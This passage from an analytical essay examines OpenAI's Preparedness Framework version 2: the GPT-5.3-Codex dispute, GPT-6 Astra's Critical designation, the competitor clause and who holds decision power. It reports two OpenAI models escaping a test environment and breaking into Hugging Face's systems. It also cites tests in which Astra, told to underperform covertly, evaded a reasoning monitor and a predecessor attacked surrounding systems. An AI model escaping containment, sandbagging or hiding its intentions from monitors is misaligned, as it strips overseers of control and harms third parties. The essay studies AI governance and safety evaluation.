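The cybersecurity requirement soon led to a dispute, which Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its tests and the company could not rule High out. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the required safeguards against misalignment, which it said broke a California law that obliges the company to follow its own framework.

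OpenAI had called its wording "ambiguous" in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, one of its Research Categories. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, agreed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified its rules before the release.

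The critics have the better case on the text. In version 2, the words "in conjunction with" appear in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards contains no such condition. Still, OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, because OpenAI says elsewhere in version 2 that it might respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for High models. Stein-Perlman, an outsider, publicly noted the problem in April 2025, in a footnote saying that the safeguards might apply only to autonomous models. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was unclear.

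OpenAI's defence is weaker on the evidence. It admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It had called the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy. Its system card reported signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work. OpenAI also conceded that its internal monitoring, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

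A lack of autonomy is also one of the five claims that OpenAI may use to meet the requirement. So even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex was safe because it wasn't autonomous. But the company would have had to make that case in a formal report, with tests it didn't yet have.

The argument lost much of its force in July, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, after reportedly operating on their own for days. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the models appeared to have reached Critical already, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*

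### GPT-6 Astra, the first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

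OpenAI had already paused some frontier training runs, including some for Astra, after the Hugging Face incident. Two weeks later it continued with smaller runs under tighter controls. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra until it had set new security requirements, and restarted a large one on 28 August. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September, initially limiting the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

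The designation rested largely on tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a target and standard tools but no hints. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and, after 29 hours, broke into a version that lacked some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, found Astra much stronger than its predecessor but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI did not use that result to argue for a lower rating, though it could have.

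Whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development" depends on when the promise took effect. In OpenAI's favour, it tightened its controls before it established that Astra was Critical, and it had new security requirements in place by the time of that designation. But it never stopped all work on Astra. Work that met the new requirements continued, and the large training run restarted four days before the designation. In February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as soon as it couldn't rule High out. By the same logic, it should have treated Astra as Critical from 7 August and halted all development then.

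The halt was also supposed to last until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI described many of Astra's safeguards in its announcement and system card, but neither document included a separate Critical standard for judging them. OpenAI said only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the phrase it uses for High models. It may have an internal standard, since it published only a summary of its Safeguards Report.

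OpenAI had also written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The update was still unfinished in mid-August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra against the Critical definition from April 2025 and cited no revised framework when it released the model. OpenAI had not promised an update, but one would have been the natural place to publish the missing standard.

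Mowshowitz predicted much of this in May 2025. He read version 2 as a plan to keep releasing models even after they crossed the Critical threshold, and OpenAI released Astra two days after designating it Critical. He also doubted that Critical was as far away as OpenAI seemed to think, and a model reached it 16 months later. His warning that pauses must come before a model becomes Critical also looks sound, because although OpenAI acted before it was certain, it had probably already trained a Critical model by then.

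It is less clear that Mowshowitz was right about safeguards, where he knew of none that would plausibly be adequate for a Critical model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The standard form of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate an exploit, compared with 92% for the form offered to approved defenders. The standard form might therefore have passed the after-mitigation test in version 1 of the framework, which supports Mowshowitz's view that the new rule changed little in practice.

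OpenAI's protection against Astra itself is less secure. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. But Astra is also better at hiding its intentions. When researchers told it to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

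## When the rules can be relaxed, and who decides

### The competitor clause

Section 4.3 of version 2, headed "Marginal risk", lets OpenAI lower its own requirements because of what a competitor has done. It applies if another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise the risk of severe harm for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, but only if:

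- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges that it is making the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this claim.

A reckless release in biology therefore wouldn't allow OpenAI to relax its rules on cybersecurity. But OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself and doesn't say who would receive the validating information.

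Suppose a rival releases a model that is High in biology. The rival has trained it to refuse requests for help with weapons, but anyone can bypass the refusals with a jailbreak posted online. OpenAI protects its own High biology model with refusals, account monitoring and identity checks for sensitive laboratory work, and it would like to drop the identity checks.

OpenAI would first have to run its biology tests on the rival's model with the refusals bypassed, and attack the rival's safeguards to see how well they hold. It could do this with a released model, but the clause also covers models that a rival has developed and not released. OpenAI could hardly confirm anything about those without the rival's help.

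Next, OpenAI would have to judge the effect on overall risk. It could argue that a terrorist can already use the rival's model and so gains nothing from OpenAI's. That is convincing only if OpenAI's model gives no better help and the rival's will stay available, for instance because its weights are public and nobody can recall them. The argument could become wrong within days if the rival fixes the jailbreak, and version 2 has no rule for restoring the old safeguards in that case.

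The public acknowledgement would be easy, because OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering its biology safeguards but wouldn't have to name the rival. It would also easily remain more protective than the rival, because it would still have its monitoring. The weaker the rival's safeguards, the more safeguards OpenAI could remove while remaining more protective. If the rival were reckless, almost the only check on OpenAI would be its own estimate of the overall risk.

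OpenAI might not need the clause. Section 4.2 includes the baseline risk from other developers' models among the factors the SAG considers when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The SAG could conclude that, with the rival's model on the market, refusals and monitoring are enough. It could rely on public evidence about the rival's safeguards, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered its standard or show that it was still more careful than the rival.

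In principle, section 4.3 changes how much protection OpenAI requires, while section 4.2 helps the SAG judge whether a particular release has enough. But because OpenAI doesn't publish the level of protection it requires, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the requirement had changed or the SAG had judged that a release met it. Their best chance would be to read the reasoning OpenAI promises to publish for major releases, which it may redact or summarise.

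### Good incentives or a race to the bottom

Mowshowitz had mixed feelings about the clause. He thought it created good incentives if everyone could agree on what counts as dangerous, because a company gains less from recklessly releasing a dangerous model when its competitors may follow. He especially liked the public acknowledgement because it would draw attention to another company's irresponsibility. He wanted OpenAI to also name the company, describe what it was doing and explain why this raised the risk so much that OpenAI had to break its promise.

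He also wanted a stricter comparison between the two companies, because under the current wording each could claim that the other was reckless. He suggested that OpenAI's model should be no more capable than the rival's, that OpenAI's protections should include everything the rival does and more, and that a trusted third party should confirm both. In the biology example, this would rule out the case where OpenAI's model gives better help. OpenAI could still use the route through section 4.2, which his review doesn't discuss.

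Mowshowitz worries most that OpenAI could easily use the clause as an excuse when it doesn't apply, particularly when the competitor is well behind. He also doubts that relaxing the rules would often be in OpenAI's interest. He writes that reckless behavior by Meta, xAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek doesn't make such behavior a good idea for OpenAI.

Other critics were harsher. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that nothing it says about safety "is carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governs its decisions. Marcus is right that the clause makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on its competitors. But in the remarks Fortune published, neither man addressed the clause's conditions,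 including the requirement that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival, which is meant to prevent such a race.

Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch thought the clause was good, mainly because of that requirement. He didn't trust OpenAI to keep to it, but he thought a promise to announce the change and share evidence was better than no promise. He also thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. He added that the framework was too weak to constrain OpenAI anyway. His argument for the clause is better than OpenAI's own. A company under competitive pressure may well cut its safeguards whatever its policy says, and the clause at least requires it to do so openly.

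OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause. When it released Astra in September 2026, it justified the decision by citing the model's own safeguards. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a competitor's model as a reason. But the situation the clause describes is no longer remote. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke that August of an urgent need to prepare for similar development outside the company.

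Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already written similar exceptions, with looser conditions than OpenAI's. Anthropic said in a footnote to its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation, but it did not promise to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

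### Who makes the decision

As in version 1, the SAG only advises, and OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) makes the decisions, including whether to accept any risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and decides how much money and staff the framework gets. Leadership can also act without the SAG, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

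Staff have a smaller role. Any employee can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the framework, which OpenAI promises to investigate, but a report doesn't stop a release.

Mowshowitz wants the Preparedness team, the SAG, the leadership and the board each to have a veto over both releases and training. Under version 2, he writes, "It's Sam Altman's call. Full stop." He concedes that the board can overrule or fire Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but doesn't think this means much in practice. The board did fire Altman in November 2023, and Mowshowitz points out that Altman had not even hand-picked that board, yet he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

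Four vetoes would make a reckless release harder, but they would also let one over-cautious group block a safe one. Altman can appoint a new SAG every year, so a veto would do little to restrain him unless SAG members had secure terms. The Preparedness team is in an even weaker position because version 2 gives it no role by name. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

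The closest thing to an extra veto came from OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system for training and testing the company's strongest models. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This gives staff below the leadership a duty to stop work when in doubt, which is close to what Mowshowitz wanted, but it doesn't cover the decision to release a model.

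### Does the framework bind OpenAI?

Mowshowitz argues more broadly that version 2 "does not commit OpenAI to anything". Leadership can make whatever decisions it wants and rewrite the framework. The SAG reviews proposed changes but sends its recommendation to the same leadership. Outside testing and independent advice are optional. If leadership and the rules conflict, Mowshowitz expects leadership to change the rules and then ignore them. He credits OpenAI for being clear about this, which he thinks is much better than making commitments it doesn't intend to keep.

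Stein-Perlman reached a similar view. He advised readers to think of OpenAI as "doing whatever leadership wants", and didn't expect the SAG, the committee or the board to object successfully. He also pointed out that OpenAI had ignored version 1's promise of independent audits. He considered the new wording on outside testing weaker but more honest.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that version 2 dropped version 1's promise to test fine-tuned models, writing that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments". According to Goldman and Kahn, he said on X that he was still happy overall to see the framework updated.

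The missing tests matter because further training can bring out abilities that prompts alone don't reveal. In OpenAI's defence, an attacker who can't fine-tune a model gains nothing from such abilities. Version 2 requires OpenAI to reassess a model if customers become able to fine-tune it and the earlier reports no longer apply. This requirement doesn't cover an attacker who steals the weights and trains the model further. OpenAI requires stronger protection against theft only once a model reaches High capability, so if its tests underestimate a model, OpenAI may also protect that model too lightly.

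Stein-Perlman says OpenAI never ran the fine-tuned tests it had promised in version 1. If so, dropping the promise did not change how OpenAI tested its models, but critics could no longer hold the company to it. Adler's example therefore supports both of Mowshowitz's points, that OpenAI could disregard a commitment and that it could later delete it.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues made the charge most systematically in September 2025, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They analyzed the framework using affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for its users. For the leadership, the SAG and the board's committee, they asked which actions the text requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows. By their definition, nobody can work around a demand or a refusal. They also compared the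 framework's priorities with a list of 24 types of AI risk compiled at MIT.

They reached three findings:

- OpenAI's framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks and demands evaluation of none.
- It encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm.
- It allows the chief executive to deploy even more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

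The finding about coverage is the least damaging. Coggins and colleagues count 21 of the 24 risk types as low priorities for OpenAI, but these include unfair discrimination, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, which a policy on mass-casualty risks was never meant to cover. They acknowledge that OpenAI tests for some of the others elsewhere. The claim that the framework "demands" nothing also follows largely from their definition, which requires a demand to be impossible to work around. They stress that the framework is materially just a PDF file, and no voluntary policy could meet that requirement.

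Their finding on Medium models is based on OpenAI's stated reason for dropping the lower levels. They are right that OpenAI may release such models without extra safeguards, but version 1 already allowed this. The phrase "Medium capabilities for severe harm" also makes these models sound more dangerous than OpenAI judged them to be.

The finding about the chief executive is the strongest, because it depends only on who has the power to decide. Coggins and colleagues weaken it with one outdated detail. They cite a 2024 announcement to say that Altman co-leads the board's safety committee, but he left it in September of that year, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

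### The restructuring and California's law

Two later changes made the charge less true than it was in May 2025. The first came that October, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions, California's in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and Delaware's in a statement of no objection. These conditions let the Safety and Security Committee require safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

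This is a real veto. Under version 2, the committee could only review decisions and ask for information, and the power to reverse them belonged to the full board, which includes Altman. Now a committee without him can stop a release, and two state officials have an interest in seeing that OpenAI respects its authority. A veto for the board was one of four that Mowshowitz had asked for, and he has in effect got it. The committee still has to learn of a problem in time and be willing to act. OpenAI's public accounts of its pauses over Astra don't mention the committee, so readers can't tell from them how actively it uses its power.

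The second change was SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026. Before then, a company that broke its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment. The law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Legal enforcement depends on which document counts as the framework. OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and also uses it as the public summary of the safety framework it needs under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When announcing that document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

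The legal document is broader than version 2 in some ways. It includes harmful manipulation, and it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than version 2's thousands of casualties. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might make that reasoning fail. This resembles Mowshowitz's request that OpenAI state its assumptions with every rating.

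But OpenAI left out its firmest promise, the requirement to halt development, even though the top tiers for cybersecurity and biology use the Preparedness Framework's definitions of Critical almost word for word. OpenAI says only that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". It also doesn't tie particular safeguards to particular tiers, as version 2 did. The complaint that OpenAI broke the law with GPT-5.3-Codex relied on that link, so a similar complaint would be harder to make under the new document.

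The document has no competitor clause either, so OpenAI could not cite one there to justify weaker safeguards. For details of who approves a release, OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework appendix that gives the chief executive the final say.

OpenAI can still rewrite the legal document. Its lawyers oversee the process, and the company must show material changes to the board's safety committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary. It must publish those changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. This would make a silent deletion of the kind Adler complained about harder than in the Preparedness Framework, which has no such rule.

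Mowshowitz's charge is now too strong as a description of OpenAI's overall obligations, since the company has a committee that can stop a release and a published framework that it must follow by law. The charge is still close to true of the Preparedness Framework, and the rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026 may not change that. OpenAI said it would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and that it intended to involve external organisations. It did not mention the competitor clause or propose changing who makes the final decision.
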